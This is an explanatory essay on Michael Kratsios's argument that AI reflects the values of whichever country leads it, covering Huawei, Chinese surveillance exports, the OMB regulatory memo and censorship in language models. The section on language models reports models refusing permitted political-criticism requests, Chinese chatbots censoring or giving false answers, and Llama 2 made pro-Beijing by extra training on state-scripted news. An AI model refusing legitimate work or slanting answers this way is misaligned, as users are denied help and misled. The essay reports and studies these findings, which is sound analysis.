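# Michael Kratsios on American AI, Democratic Values and China, 2019 to 2026

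## Kratsios's role in 2019 and the argument in outline

Michael Kratsios is an American technology official who has directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) since 2025. He also worked there during Donald Trump's first presidency, and in 2019 and 2020 he argued that artificial intelligence (AI) would carry the values of whichever country led in it. He concluded that the United States and its democratic allies had to stay ahead of China, and he argued that heavy regulation would make them lose their lead. This values argument combines a prediction about how a technology spreads with advice on how to regulate it, and a reader can accept the prediction without the advice.

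Kratsios was a principal at Thiel Capital, an investment firm, before entering government. According to Tech Policy Press (2025), he joined the White House in 2017 as deputy chief technology officer. The post of US Chief Technology Officer (CTO) was vacant from Trump's inauguration until the Senate confirmed Kratsios on 1 August 2019. The government-technology news site MeriTalk reported that the vote was unanimous and that he was the fourth person to hold the post. The Congressional Record (2019) lists the position for which he was confirmed as "an Associate Director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy", while his official White House biography gives his title as CTO.

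He also led American delegations to G7 and G20 technology meetings and to the ministerial council of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, so foreign ministers heard the argument from one of the people who shaped the policy at home. After Trump left office in 2021, Kratsios became a managing director at Scale AI, a data company. In March 2025 the Senate confirmed him as OSTP director by 74 votes to 25, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Aide Who Will Lead AI Policy Wins Senate Confirmation* (2025).

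### The American AI Initiative

Trump launched the American AI Initiative, his administration's national strategy for AI, by signing *Executive Order 13859* (2019) on 11 February 2019. The order's opening section already linked leadership to values. Trump declared there that American leadership mattered for the economy, for national security and for "shaping the global evolution of AI" in line with the nation's "values, policies, and priorities". Kratsios quoted that sentence seven months later.

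The formula is loose. Policies and priorities change with each administration, and the order repeatedly puts "American values" next to civil liberties and privacy without defining the term. The White House website about AI later listed the values as freedom, human rights, the rule of law, stable institutions, privacy, respect for intellectual property, and opportunity for everyone. Intellectual property was as much a trade grievance against China as a democratic principle, so "values" also included some commercial interests.

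Five headings organise the launch text, the White House's *Accelerating America's Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019):

- Research: agencies were to give AI priority in their research and development (R&D) spending.
- Resources: they were to make federal data, models and computing power easier for outside researchers to use.
- Governance: agencies were to write guidance for regulators, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led work on technical standards.
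- Workforce: fellowships, apprenticeships and training programmes were to favour AI skills.
- International engagement: the administration would open foreign markets to American AI companies and protect the American advantage against "strategic competitors and foreign adversaries".

Neither document mentions China, but Trump also asked for a separate action plan to protect American AI and allowed his officials to classify all of it.

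By September Kratsios had renamed the governance pillar. He now described it as removing "barriers to AI innovation" and put both the guidance and the standards under that title. Either name fits the order, in which Trump asked the budget office for guidance that would lower barriers to AI while protecting civil liberties and privacy. Trump set a deadline of 180 days, which ran out around 10 August 2019. NIST released its standards plan that month, but the regulatory guidance was late. Kratsios told his September audience that officials were still developing it, and the White House did not propose a draft until January 2020.

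The order provided no funding. It directed agency heads to budget whatever was "appropriate" for a priority, within the funds that Congress gave them. Congress later wrote the five lines of effort into law in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, according to the White House archive.

### The campaign against Huawei

On the day Trump signed the order, his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, was in Budapest warning allies about the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei was the world's biggest maker of telecoms equipment, and the American government feared that China could use the company's equipment for espionage (Wroughton and Szakacs, 2019, *Pompeo warns allies Huawei presence complicates partnership with U.S.*, Reuters). Several European countries were choosing suppliers for 5G, the next generation of mobile networks. Pompeo said that if they put Huawei equipment near important American systems,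 it would be "more difficult for us to partner alongside them" (also quoted in DW's *US may limit ties with nations partnering with Huawei*, 2019).

Much of the American case rested on a Chinese law. The Hill's *Trump tech chief criticizes Chinese surveillance in first major international remarks* traced the worry to a 2017 intelligence law that requires Chinese companies to "assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work". This argument doesn't require proof of past spying, because it concerns what the Chinese state could demand later. Kratsios went further and accused Huawei of actual espionage, but the company denied wrongdoing.

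The administration backed its warnings with restrictions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Huawei and U.S. Law*, in May 2019 it added Huawei to the Entity List, which limits what American companies may export to listed foreign firms. On the same day, Trump declared a national emergency over the threat from foreign adversaries to American communications technology. In November, the Federal Communications Commission barred telecoms carriers from spending certain federal subsidies on Huawei products, which affected rural carriers most.

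The allies were harder to persuade. The European Union had declined to impose a full ban on Huawei, and late in 2019 5Gradar's *Trump advisor urges EU countries to "take a stand" against Huawei 5G* listed Hungary, Finland and Germany among the countries that planned to use the company's equipment. Britain had put off its decision until after a general election.

Kratsios treated 5G and AI as one problem. In November 2019, at the Web Summit technology conference in Lisbon, he complained that countries were still considering Chinese companies for both. Pairing them gave the values argument a concrete case, but it is much harder to identify who controls AI than who controls a telephone network. A network has a supplier and a maintenance contract, so the firm that might abuse it is known, whereas researchers publish AI techniques and competitors copy them.

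### The speech of September 2019

Kratsios gave a short version of the argument on 10 September 2019, six weeks after his confirmation, at the National Press Club in Washington. His host was the Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. The Center for Data Innovation (2019) had just put the United States ahead of China and the European Union, "at least for now".

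Most of the speech, which the host published as *Remarks By Michael Kratsios, U.S. CTO, at Center for Data Innovation Forum* (2019), is about that lead. He said the United States had roughly 2,000 AI companies, more than double the number in the next country, and 17 of the world's 32 AI "unicorns", start-ups worth more than $1 billion. American venture capital funding for AI in 2018 was about twice that of the closest competitor. Among some of the largest technology companies, American firms had spent about six times as much on AI research as foreign ones. Six of the ten best universities for AI were American, and scholars cited American AI papers 83 percent more than the world average.

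He also announced that the administration had for the first time added up federal spending on non-defence AI research agency by agency. The total was nearly $1 billion for the 2020 budget. He said the government had spent about $1 billion on AI research in 2016, including defence. The Pentagon kept its total secret, but its publicly known programmes came to nearly another $1 billion.

Kratsios used these figures to dispute the common claim that China was outspending America. He said people were comparing "apples to oranges", because the American figures cover only research in a single year, while the Chinese announcements are of a different kind. His objection is fair, but his own comparison has a smaller fault of the same type. He compared the president's 2020 budget, which is a request to Congress, with money the government had spent in 2016.

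None of the figures is about values. They show that American companies and universities were ahead, and Kratsios was proud that the government did not pick winners among them. But if AI takes its character from whoever leads, then the leaders in his account were some 2,000 private companies, and nothing in the figures shows what those companies were selling or to whom. Values enter the speech after the figures, as a contrast between two kinds of state:

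"Authoritarian nations look at new technologies as another way to control their people," Kratsios said, then mentioned surveillance, limits on speech and violations of basic rights. "This is not the American way," he said, describing the American vision as "rooted in the rule of law, respect for rights, and the spirit of freedom".

A few sentences later he described the American AI Initiative as "our strategy to ensure American dominance in artificial intelligence". He closed by promising to "keep winning". He discussed democratic allies under the fifth pillar, where he welcomed the AI principles the United States had adopted with other countries at the OECD in May.

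The word "dominance" was therefore part of Kratsios's argument from 2019, though he used it more in Trump's second term. He himself traced "American AI dominance" back to steps Trump took in 2018 in Kratsios (2025), *Statement before the Subcommittee on Science, Manufacturing, and Competitiveness*, testimony he gave six years to the day after the Press Club speech.

### The texts and the steps of the argument

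Kratsios spread the argument over speeches and opinion pieces for different audiences. These are the main ones:

- 11 February 2019: *Why the U.S. Needs a Strategy for AI*, an opinion piece in WIRED for the launch of the Initiative.
- 28 February 2019: a keynote on the executive order at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, with video in CNAS's *The White House* (2019).
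- 21 May 2019: a speech at the OECD in Paris, the day before the adoption of its AI principles.
- 10 September 2019: the speech at the Center for Data Innovation in Washington.
- 7 November 2019: the speech at Web Summit in Lisbon.
- 7 January 2020: *AI That Reflects American Values*, an opinion piece for Bloomberg on the draft regulatory guidance.
- 20 February 2020: a public conversation at the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, on American technology leadership.
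- 27 May 2020: *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy*, an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal.

Two of these dates differ from those in the White House's *Speeches, Testimony, and Interviews*, which lists the Paris speech under 22 May and the Press Club speech under 18 September. Those are probably the days staff posted the texts.

Put together, the texts yield an argument in four steps:

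1. **AI reflects the values of the countries that lead in it.** If the United States, Europe and their allies led together, Kratsios said in Lisbon, "our core values will continue to underpin" new technologies, as MeriTalk (2019) quoted him.
2. **The Chinese government uses technology to control its citizens, and it exports that control.** It "continues extending its authoritarianism abroad", he said in the same speech, according to AP's *US Tech Official*.
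3. **Heavy regulation would hand China the lead.** In the Paris speech, whose full text is on the database LittleSis, he warned that a rush to "onerous and duplicative regulations" would help authoritarian governments. The technology site VentureBeat reported the same warning at the time.
4. **America must therefore lead, regulate lightly and work with other democracies.**

Kratsios asserted the link between leadership and values more often than he explained it. The executive order suggests two ways leadership might spread values. Trump asked for a plan to give the United States leading roles in the bodies that write technical standards, and people who write a standard can build their preferences into it. He also wanted open markets for American AI, and a foreign buyer of an American product gets its design choices, including any privacy protections. Both routes are plausible, but they would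 spread democratic values only if the American standards and products reflected those values.

The warning about regulation also rests on the assumption that rules mainly slow companies down. But Trump wrote in the order that the country had to foster "public trust and confidence in AI technologies" to get their full benefit, and some rules may build that trust. Kratsios could answer that he objected only to onerous or duplicative rules. He would then have to say which rules those are, and the slogan about China doesn't help identify them.

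Dominance and partnership are also in some tension. Kratsios's hosts in September had listed the European Union among America's leading competitors, and several of the figures he cited compared America with every other country, including allies. This makes it harder to reconcile the two aims by saying that America should dominate its adversaries and cooperate with its friends. In Lisbon, he told a largely European audience about "the combined power of the U.S., Europe, and our allies", but a European government could share his view of China and still wonder how much of that power would be its own.

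The case for an American lead also depends on the claim that China exports techno-authoritarianism, the use of digital technology to watch, censor and control people. A lead in research does not stop a government from watching its own citizens with tools it already has. If Chinese techno-authoritarianism stayed inside China, it would still be a grave matter for the Chinese, but it would give Portugal or Germany little reason to choose one supplier over another. In the September speech, Kratsios said that authoritarian governments use AI to control "their people" and did not mention people in other countries. He added the danger to other countries two months later in Lisbon, with Huawei as his chief example.

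## The claim that Chinese technology spreads authoritarian control

Kratsios gave what The Hill called his first major international remarks at Web Summit in Lisbon on 7 November 2019. Much of what he said there about repression inside China holds up. His claim that China spreads this repression abroad is harder to judge, because his example was a telecoms company accused of spying, while the better evidence concerns surveillance cameras and, more recently, chatbots.

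### The Web Summit speech

Kratsios began with the values he said America and Europe share. He also praised America's "unrivaled economic system". Business Insider's *One of Trump's top tech advisors hit out at China and Huawei* (2019) described the crowd as baffled and at times annoyed.

Kratsios then said that China's government had "built an advanced authoritarian state by twisting technology", according to long extracts printed by the technology site Verdict. He said it monitored what people wrote online and blocked information through the Great Firewall, the national system of internet censorship. The Communist Party used technology to "control and imprison dissidents, activists and minorities", including the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang. It also degraded its citizens with "a dystopian credit score".

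Kratsios went on to say that China was extending this authoritarianism abroad, and that "in no case is this more clear than with Huawei". He said that Chinese law obliges Huawei to help the intelligence services, and he cited news reports that data had been stolen from the headquarters of the African Union, where Huawei had installed equipment.

Kratsios compared the choice over 5G and AI with the decision to let China into the World Trade Organization in 2001. Western leaders had expected China to liberalise as trade grew. Instead, he said, China stole intellectual property, made foreign companies hand over technology and now demanded access to the data on any server in the country. He warned that governments risked repeating the mistake if they let Chinese companies build their networks.

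Kratsios was right that people had expected trade to change China. Lawrence Summers, then Treasury Secretary, said in 1999 that "economic development tends to bring democratization in its wake", a remark quoted in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025). But the failure of that expectation doesn't by itself show that trade with China would change other countries, which was Kratsios's warning about 5G. That warning needs separate evidence, because China could resist foreign influence and still have little power over its customers.

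Kratsios finished by asking Europe for help. The United States was already restricting Chinese telecoms equipment, foreign investment and exports to human rights abusers, but MeriTalk reported him saying "we cannot do this without Europe". According to NTD (2019), he wanted the technology of the future to be "built by us with our values".

Huawei replied the same day that Kratsios's allegations were "hypocritical and manifestly false". Its spokesman said that employees owned the whole company and that its equipment had never been involved in a serious cybersecurity breach in 32 years. Like Kratsios, he appealed to Europe's values, calling the American government's conduct "an insult to European core values". Huawei had a booth at the conference, and one of its chairmen gave a keynote. Its European customers seemed untroubled, and Huawei said they accounted for half of its 65 commercial 5G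 deals (Waldersee, 2019, *U.S. official criticizes countries 'opening their arms' to Chinese 5G*, Reuters).

### Checking the factual claims

The claim about Xinjiang is well supported, and people who dislike Kratsios's framing accept it. Emmie Hine and Luciano Floridi, then at the University of Oxford, want the United States and China to cooperate on AI. Yet in *Artificial intelligence with American values and Chinese characteristics* (2022), they describe the Uyghurs as subject to "AI-supported profiling and detention", citing the journalist Paul Mozur. They conclude that the world must condemn such oppression.

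The "dystopian credit score" is the weakest of his claims about life in China. Specialists on the social credit system have long disputed the idea that every citizen has a single score. By 2019 the system was closer to a mix of blacklists, such as those of people who had defied court orders to pay their debts, and local trials, some of which did award points. A 2021 joint statement by the American government and the European Union, quoted by Hine and Floridi, criticised social scoring by authoritarian governments but still described them as "piloting" it.

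Kratsios used the idea again in the Wall Street Journal on 27 May 2020. In the extract on the archived White House site, he wrote that the Communist Party was "reportedly" using AI to find and punish critics of its response to the pandemic. He said it was also introducing "a type of coronavirus social-credit score", which used colour codes to determine who could go out and who had to quarantine.

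The codes existed, but Kratsios prejudged their purpose in the label he gave them. Sorting people by their risk of infection is a public-health measure, even if it is intrusive, and many democracies also restricted movement in 2020. It becomes political control when officials use the codes against people for their politics. Officials in Zhengzhou did this in 2022, when they turned bank customers' codes red to stop them from protesting over frozen deposits. Kratsios had no such case to cite in 2020, though the risk already existed.

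Kratsios said that China's intelligence law requires Chinese companies to cooperate "no matter where the company operates". He inferred that the law reaches abroad, which is reasonable because Huawei's executives and most of its engineers live in China, where the police can reach them. Huawei has answered that it is a private company, but the law applies to private companies too. However, the legal power to demand help is not evidence that the government has used it.

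Kratsios called the reported theft of data from the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa "perhaps the most disturbing account of espionage" and said the data went to servers in Shanghai every night. According to Waldersee, the story goes back to the French newspaper Le Monde, which reported in 2018 that Beijing had used Huawei equipment to take the data for five years. Huawei replied that it had no access to the data and that the Union's own staff ran the systems. The Union also rejected the claim that Huawei had been involved in a breach.

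These denials don't settle much, and the allegation remains plausible but unproven. An organisation has reason to play down a theft by a foreign donor it depends on, and China had paid for and built the Union's $200 million headquarters. But China's role in the building also weakens the case against Huawei in particular, because the Chinese government would have had other ways to get at the computers inside.

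Even if every detail is true, the story is a poor example of the exported authoritarianism Kratsios had promised to show. Chinese spies would have done serious harm by reading African diplomats' files, but that is espionage, which democracies practise too, and it would not have given any African government more power over its citizens. The Wall Street Journal had already published a better example in August 2019, when it reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. Beraja and colleagues cite that report, though Huawei denied the allegation as well.

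### Selling surveillance tools

Kratsios conflated two ways a country can export its values. Its companies can sell foreign governments equipment to watch their own people, or they can sell products with the home government's censorship built in. The evidence for each has to be judged separately.

Two months before the Lisbon speech, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), one of the first broad surveys of surveillance tools. He and a few volunteers searched news reports, company documents and other public sources on 176 countries for "smart city" platforms, facial recognition and smart policing systems. They recorded whether each country had such technology, but not how much it had or whether its use was lawful.

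Feldstein found AI surveillance technology in at least 75 countries. Chinese companies supplied it to 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. American companies supplied 32, led by IBM with 11 countries, Palantir with nine and Cisco with six. Among advanced democracies, 51 percent used AI surveillance, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies.

Uneven disclosure may skew these percentages. Democracies are richer and publish more about what they buy, while Feldstein warned that many governments hide their surveillance. He added that Huawei may have an incentive to advertise its systems while other companies keep theirs quiet, so publicity could explain some of Huawei's lead. The video-surveillance publication IPVM complained in *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* that he had undercounted the spread of the technology and underestimated the Chinese camera maker Hikvision.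 The index does establish that China supplied the most countries and that there were many other suppliers.

Beraja and three fellow economists asked whether Chinese companies sell disproportionately to undemocratic governments. They collected data on 1,636 deals from 2008 to 2021 in facial recognition and related surveillance AI. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, but the United States was close behind with 215.

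A simple count of buyers would mislead, because autocracies tend to be poorer and buy less advanced technology of any kind. The economists therefore compared surveillance AI with other advanced goods, such as robotics, from the same exporter. In simplified form, they estimated:

$$\text{trade} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Autocracy} + \beta_2\,\text{AI} + \beta_3\,(\text{Autocracy} \times \text{AI}) + \text{controls}$$

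Here "trade" is 1 if the exporter sells a given technology to a given country and 0 if it doesn't, and "Autocracy" includes weak democracies. β₃ measures the extra tendency to sell surveillance AI to undemocratic buyers. It was 0.22, or 22 percentage points, for China and −0.015 for the United States, though the US figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is the best evidence for Kratsios's claim, stronger than anything he cited, but it is imprecise. The standard error on the Chinese figure is about 10 points, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42. American companies may also announce fewer of their sales to autocracies. To check for this, the economists removed the United States from their comparisons between China and the rest of the world, and the results barely changed.

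Their explanation, which rests partly on their earlier research, also gives the values argument something it lacked, an account of how a government's aims can shape a technology. Chinese police forces buy facial recognition, in part to suppress unrest, and give the companies that supply it access to large amounts of surveillance footage. The companies use this data to improve their products, and those that win police contracts become more likely to export. But this explanation covers only surveillance equipment, so it doesn't show that whichever country leads in AI generally will shape all of the technology to fit its politics.

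One objection is that the importing countries' governments decide how to use the tools. Feldstein agreed and called the quality of a country's governance the most important factor in whether it uses surveillance for repression. The French city of Marseille hired the Chinese company ZTE in 2016 for a surveillance network with nearly a thousand cameras, and France remains a democracy. Beraja and colleagues found no erosion of electoral institutions in mature democracies that imported Chinese surveillance AI.

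Autocracies and weak democracies, however, bought more of the technology from China in years of political unrest, but not more of other advanced Chinese goods. These purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their elections and other institutions. Feldstein adds that Chinese sales often come with cheap loans, which let governments such as those of Uganda and Laos buy systems they might not otherwise afford.

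It is unclear how much the equipment itself contributes to the decline. A government that is already becoming more authoritarian will buy cameras and rig elections at the same time, and the economists describe the imports as part of a wider effort to consolidate power. At the least, China is making the tools of repression easier to get where institutions are weak. That is a good reason to control surveillance exports, including American ones. It is a weaker reason for Kratsios's Portuguese audience to fear for its own freedom, though he had told them that Chinese technology would undermine the freedoms of "all citizens of the world".

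### Censorship built into language models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, hardly figured in the 2019 debate. They are now the most direct test of the idea that AI carries the values of the country that makes it. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a chatbot to the public.

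Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

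Two further comparisons suggest that government rules are part of the cause. The gap between Chinese and American models was smaller on less sensitive questions, which wouldn't be expected if the Chinese models were simply less capable. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, was also the only one tested in a version that predated the 2023 rules. Pan and Xu caution that they can't prove causation, and that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its openness.

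In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The underlying rates were modest. On one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 model echoed such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported. CAISI was also hardly neutral, since the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, released the results with the message that "American AI dominates".

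How much the censorship affects foreigners depends largely on whether it persists in other languages, and tests have produced different results. CAISI found that answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, 2025). *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports almost identical censorship in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin when three Chinese chatbots were given more than a hundred prompts. Companies can add filters to a public chatbot that are absent from the underlying model, which may explain the difference.

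The censorship also affects questions unrelated to China. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to Communist Party messaging in about one in three answers, and DeepSeek in about one in four. This is much closer to what Kratsios warned of than the African Union story is, because a user in a free country can receive Chinese state doctrine in reply to a question that isn't about China.

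American models have a similar problem. A study in Nature, which Osmonbekov (2026) described in Fortune, found Chinese state media in AI training data. The researchers then asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84 percent of the time for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 88 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus.

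To test how news scripted by the Chinese state affects a model, the researchers also gave Meta's Llama 2, an American model, extra training on 6,400 such items. The retrained model gave a more pro-Beijing answer than the original almost 80 percent of the time.

Osmonbekov also reported tests in which Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models, nearly all of them American, to write political criticism of various governments. The models refused 34 percent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 percent of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote none of the requested protest flyers about Xi Jinping but all five about Donald Trump. Two of the American models, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, refused no requests, so companies can prevent such refusals.

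These findings support Kratsios's worry but weaken the case for his remedy. Chinese censorship does spread through AI, but some of it enters models built in California through the Chinese-language internet, and an American lead in AI would not remove that part.

A model's country of origin isn't a reliable guide to its politics either. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and then rate how favourable each description was. The ratings differed between regions, broadly as Kratsios would expect, but they also differed among the American models, notably on progressive values. A country that leads in AI has several sets of values, and its companies choose which of them their models reflect.

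### American surveillance and the "clash of civilisations"

During the Lisbon speech, someone at the back of the audience shouted the name of Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who exposed American mass surveillance in 2013. The shout drew the only burst of applause while Kratsios was on stage, according to Business Insider. Snowden was a star speaker at the same conference, appearing by video link from Russia.

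The heckler had a point, and American surveillance isn't limited to foreign intelligence. Feldstein describes how Baltimore police secretly photographed residents from planes and used facial recognition to arrest protesters. Kratsios's best reply would be that Americans, unlike Uyghurs in Xinjiang, can find out about such programmes, sue over them and vote out the people responsible. That is a real moral difference, and surveillance in Baltimore is not comparable to mass detention.

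But the reply is much more convincing for Americans than for the people he was addressing, because a Portuguese citizen whose messages an American agency reads has no vote in American elections. A European might reasonably distrust both countries on espionage, which was Kratsios's main charge against Huawei. She could still prefer the American risk because the United States is an ally and China is not, but that reason has little to do with how either country treats its own citizens.

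Hine and Floridi object to the whole idea of a contest between value systems. They compared American and Chinese policy documents, partly by counting words, and concluded that people who describe a "clash of civilisations" are projecting a moment of political tension into the future. They found that the Trump administration's "American values" changed from one document to the next, and called them a "nationalistic rallying cry" defined in opposition to China. The administration's 2020 report on its AI strategy promised that America and its allies would shape AI "for the good of the American people", and Hine and Floridi doubted that the allies would accept those terms.

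Hine and Floridi's criticism of the rhetoric is convincing, but it weakens the warning about China less, because Kratsios blamed the Chinese government and the Communist Party and his case doesn't need a theory of civilisations. Hine and Floridi rely on such a theory more than he does. They trace American policy to the Protestant work ethic and Chinese policy to Confucianism, then look for common ground between the two. But a police force that buys facial recognition to suppress protests is following orders from a party, and Confucianism does little to explain those orders. Hine and Floridi hope that dialogue can produce a shared vision of AI, but concede that China's use of AI to abuse human rights may prevent this.

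## The claim that light regulation and shared principles protect democratic values

Kratsios wanted democracies to put their values into AI without writing many new rules for it. Bloomberg published his article *AI That Reflects American Values* on 7 January 2020, and the White House reposted the opening on its website. He wrote that concerns about privacy, big technology companies and "technology-enabled authoritarianism in China and elsewhere" had people wondering whether they must choose between AI and their "moral compass". He called this "a false choice", because America could develop AI that reflected "freedom, human rights and respect for human dignity". He had already said at Web Summit that "we don't need to impose preemptive, overly burdensome, and innovation-killing regulations" to keep those values (quoted in Digital Liberty's *U.S. CTO Advocates for American-European Cooperation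 at Web Summit*).

Kratsios had argued against giving up AI, an easy position to oppose because few people held it. Most of his critics wanted the technology too, but with firmer rules on how companies could use it. To answer them, he had to show that freedom and human rights would survive without such rules. In support, he offered a set of regulatory principles that the White House proposed that day.

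### The regulatory memo

The principles came in a draft memo from Russell Vought, acting director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews new federal regulations. OMB invited public comments a week later in its *Request for Comments on a Draft Memorandum* (2020). Vought signed the final version on 17 November 2020, two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election.

Vought (2020), in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, addressed federal agencies, not companies. He told the agencies what to consider before they regulated AI in the private sector, so a company that ignored all ten principles would have broken no rule. In brief, they are:

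1. **Public trust:** promote reliable and trustworthy AI.
2. **Public participation:** let people comment on proposed rules.
3. **Scientific integrity:** rely on good evidence and be open about it.
4. **Risk assessment:** decide which risks are acceptable, without trying to remove them all.
5. **Benefits and costs:** choose the approach with the largest net benefit.
6. **Flexibility:** ask for performance and leave the technical design to companies.
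7. **Fairness:** consider whether an application would increase or reduce discrimination.
8. **Transparency:** consider whether people need to know that AI is in use.
9. **Safety and security:** guard against failures, attacks and misuse.
10. **Coordination:** work with other agencies so that policies are consistent.

The cost-benefit test is the main limit on new rules. An agency first has to conclude that a federal rule is necessary. It then estimates the benefits and costs of each option, in money where possible, including voluntary standards, pilot programmes, exemptions from existing rules and doing nothing. Vought also told agencies not to hold AI to an "impossibly high standard", but to compare it with the people or machines it would replace, which also make mistakes. Most of this was ordinary regulatory practice, and Vought took the net-benefit rule from an executive order that Bill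 Clinton signed in 1993.

The final version was friendlier to regulation in some places. Vought now accepted that "narrowly tailored and evidence-based regulations" could help American companies compete, that rules which reduce accidents can build public trust, and that agencies might need rules to protect privacy. But he also told agencies to avoid mandates that would harm innovation, and added that regulators should presumably permit an AI application if it lowers a risk. He explicitly included independent regulatory agencies and gave agencies until 17 May 2021 to submit plans for following the memo. By then Joe Biden was president, so an administration that had not written the memo would decide how much it mattered.

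Vought left the government's own use of AI out of both versions of the memo. This is a large gap in the values argument, because Kratsios's criticism of China was mainly about the state's use of AI against its citizens. The memo would not have covered an American police department that bought facial recognition to watch protesters. In December 2020, Trump signed a separate order on federal agencies' use of AI, but it did not cover local police.

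### How the principles would apply to a medical diagnostic

Suppose a company sells software that looks for cancer in scans. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already regulates medical devices, and according to NTD, the White House used the agency's work on AI devices as an example when it announced the principles. Software that changes after approval as it learns from new data is a harder problem, and Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* lists it among the areas that need new rules. The FDA might therefore consider making the company retest its software after every major update.

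Under the memo, the FDA would publish its evidence and ask for comments. It would weigh the harm from faulty updates against the cost of the tests and the harm to patients who wait longer for a better version. It would set a required level of accuracy without prescribing how to reach it, and consider whether patients should know that software had analysed their scans. It might run a pilot programme first. These steps are sensible, and the ten principles would still allow the FDA to require the tests.

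The principles help less when they conflict. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with cancer, 80 belong to a majority group and 20 to a minority. Radiologists miss 15 of the cancers, 12 in the majority and three in the minority. The software misses ten, five of them in the minority. Total misses fall by a third, but the share of minority patients whose cancer is missed rises from 15 to 25 percent.

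Under Vought's presumption, the FDA should permit this software because it lowers the overall risk, but under his fairness principle, the agency should consider the worse result for the minority. He did not rank the two, so an official could cite the memo to justify either requiring a fix before sale or allowing the product as it is. Cost-benefit analysis can't settle the matter until someone decides how much weight to give the unequal distribution of errors. The memo leaves that value judgment to whoever runs the agency.

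### China as a reason not to regulate

Vought's draft does not mention China, but Kratsios linked the two when he promoted it on Twitter two days after its release. He wrote that innovation "underpinned by American values is critical to countering tech-enabled authoritarianism".

In a speech to the OECD in Paris in May 2019, Kratsios warned that a rush to regulate would "only cede our competitive edge to authoritarian governments". He also argued that governments should act on evidence of harm, not fear, and that they could gather this evidence only by allowing innovation first. LittleSis dates the speech to May 2020, but Kratsios said in it that the OECD would unveil its AI principles "tomorrow", which it did on 22 May 2019.

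This last point is fair for uses of AI that nobody has tried, but some of the evidence was already available by 2019. *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'* (Roberts, Cowls and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 study which found that commercial systems for guessing a person's gender from a photograph were much less accurate for darker-skinned women. Kratsios also didn't say how much evidence would be enough, which a government that waits for evidence should do.

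He also offered no evidence that regulation would give China the lead. The risk depends on what a rule restricts. Limits on research in American laboratories would slow them but not their Chinese counterparts, whereas a rule about which products may be sold applies to every seller. The European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, covers any company that puts an AI system on the European market, so Chinese companies have to comply. The costs of compliance may still fall hardest on European start-ups, which depend most on that market, but this would make them less competitive against American companies as well as Chinese ones.

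China's example also counts against the argument. Chinese chatbots must pass security assessments, yet DeepSeek has competed with American companies, so strict rules do not always make a country fall behind in AI.

Kratsios's criticism of Europe was better when he was specific. On 20 February 2020, the day after the Commission published a white paper on regulating AI, he told an audience at the Hudson Institute that the paper "clumsily attempts to bucket" technologies as either high-risk or not high-risk (Nextgov's *White House Tech Chief Calls Europe's AI Principles Clumsy* (2020)). Boyd (2020), who reported the remarks, suggested he might be reading too much into a white paper. But *Europe's Strategy for AI Regulation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also criticised the two categories, because risk comes in degrees and many moderately risky systems would face the heaviest rules. CSIS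 still thought the white paper was a promising template in other respects.

The Commission's 2021 proposal met much of this objection by setting four levels of risk. Vought had also recommended a "tiered approach", so the two governments were closer on method than Kratsios's remarks suggested. They differed more on what the law should forbid. Vought's memo contained no bans, while the Commission proposed to ban social scoring, which Kratsios had called dystopian when he described China. The EU kept that ban in the law it adopted in 2024. Banning one of techno-authoritarianism's best-known tools is a direct way to keep it out of democracies.

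European rules may be weaker in practice than on paper. CSIS's *Two Western Roads to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* raised doubts about Europe's capacity to enforce new AI rules, given its trouble enforcing its data protection law. Roberts and colleagues add that under the 2021 proposal most makers of high-risk systems would check their own compliance. These weaknesses are a good reason to fund enforcement, but they also make the European approach look less "heavy" than Kratsios feared.

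### Principles shared with allies

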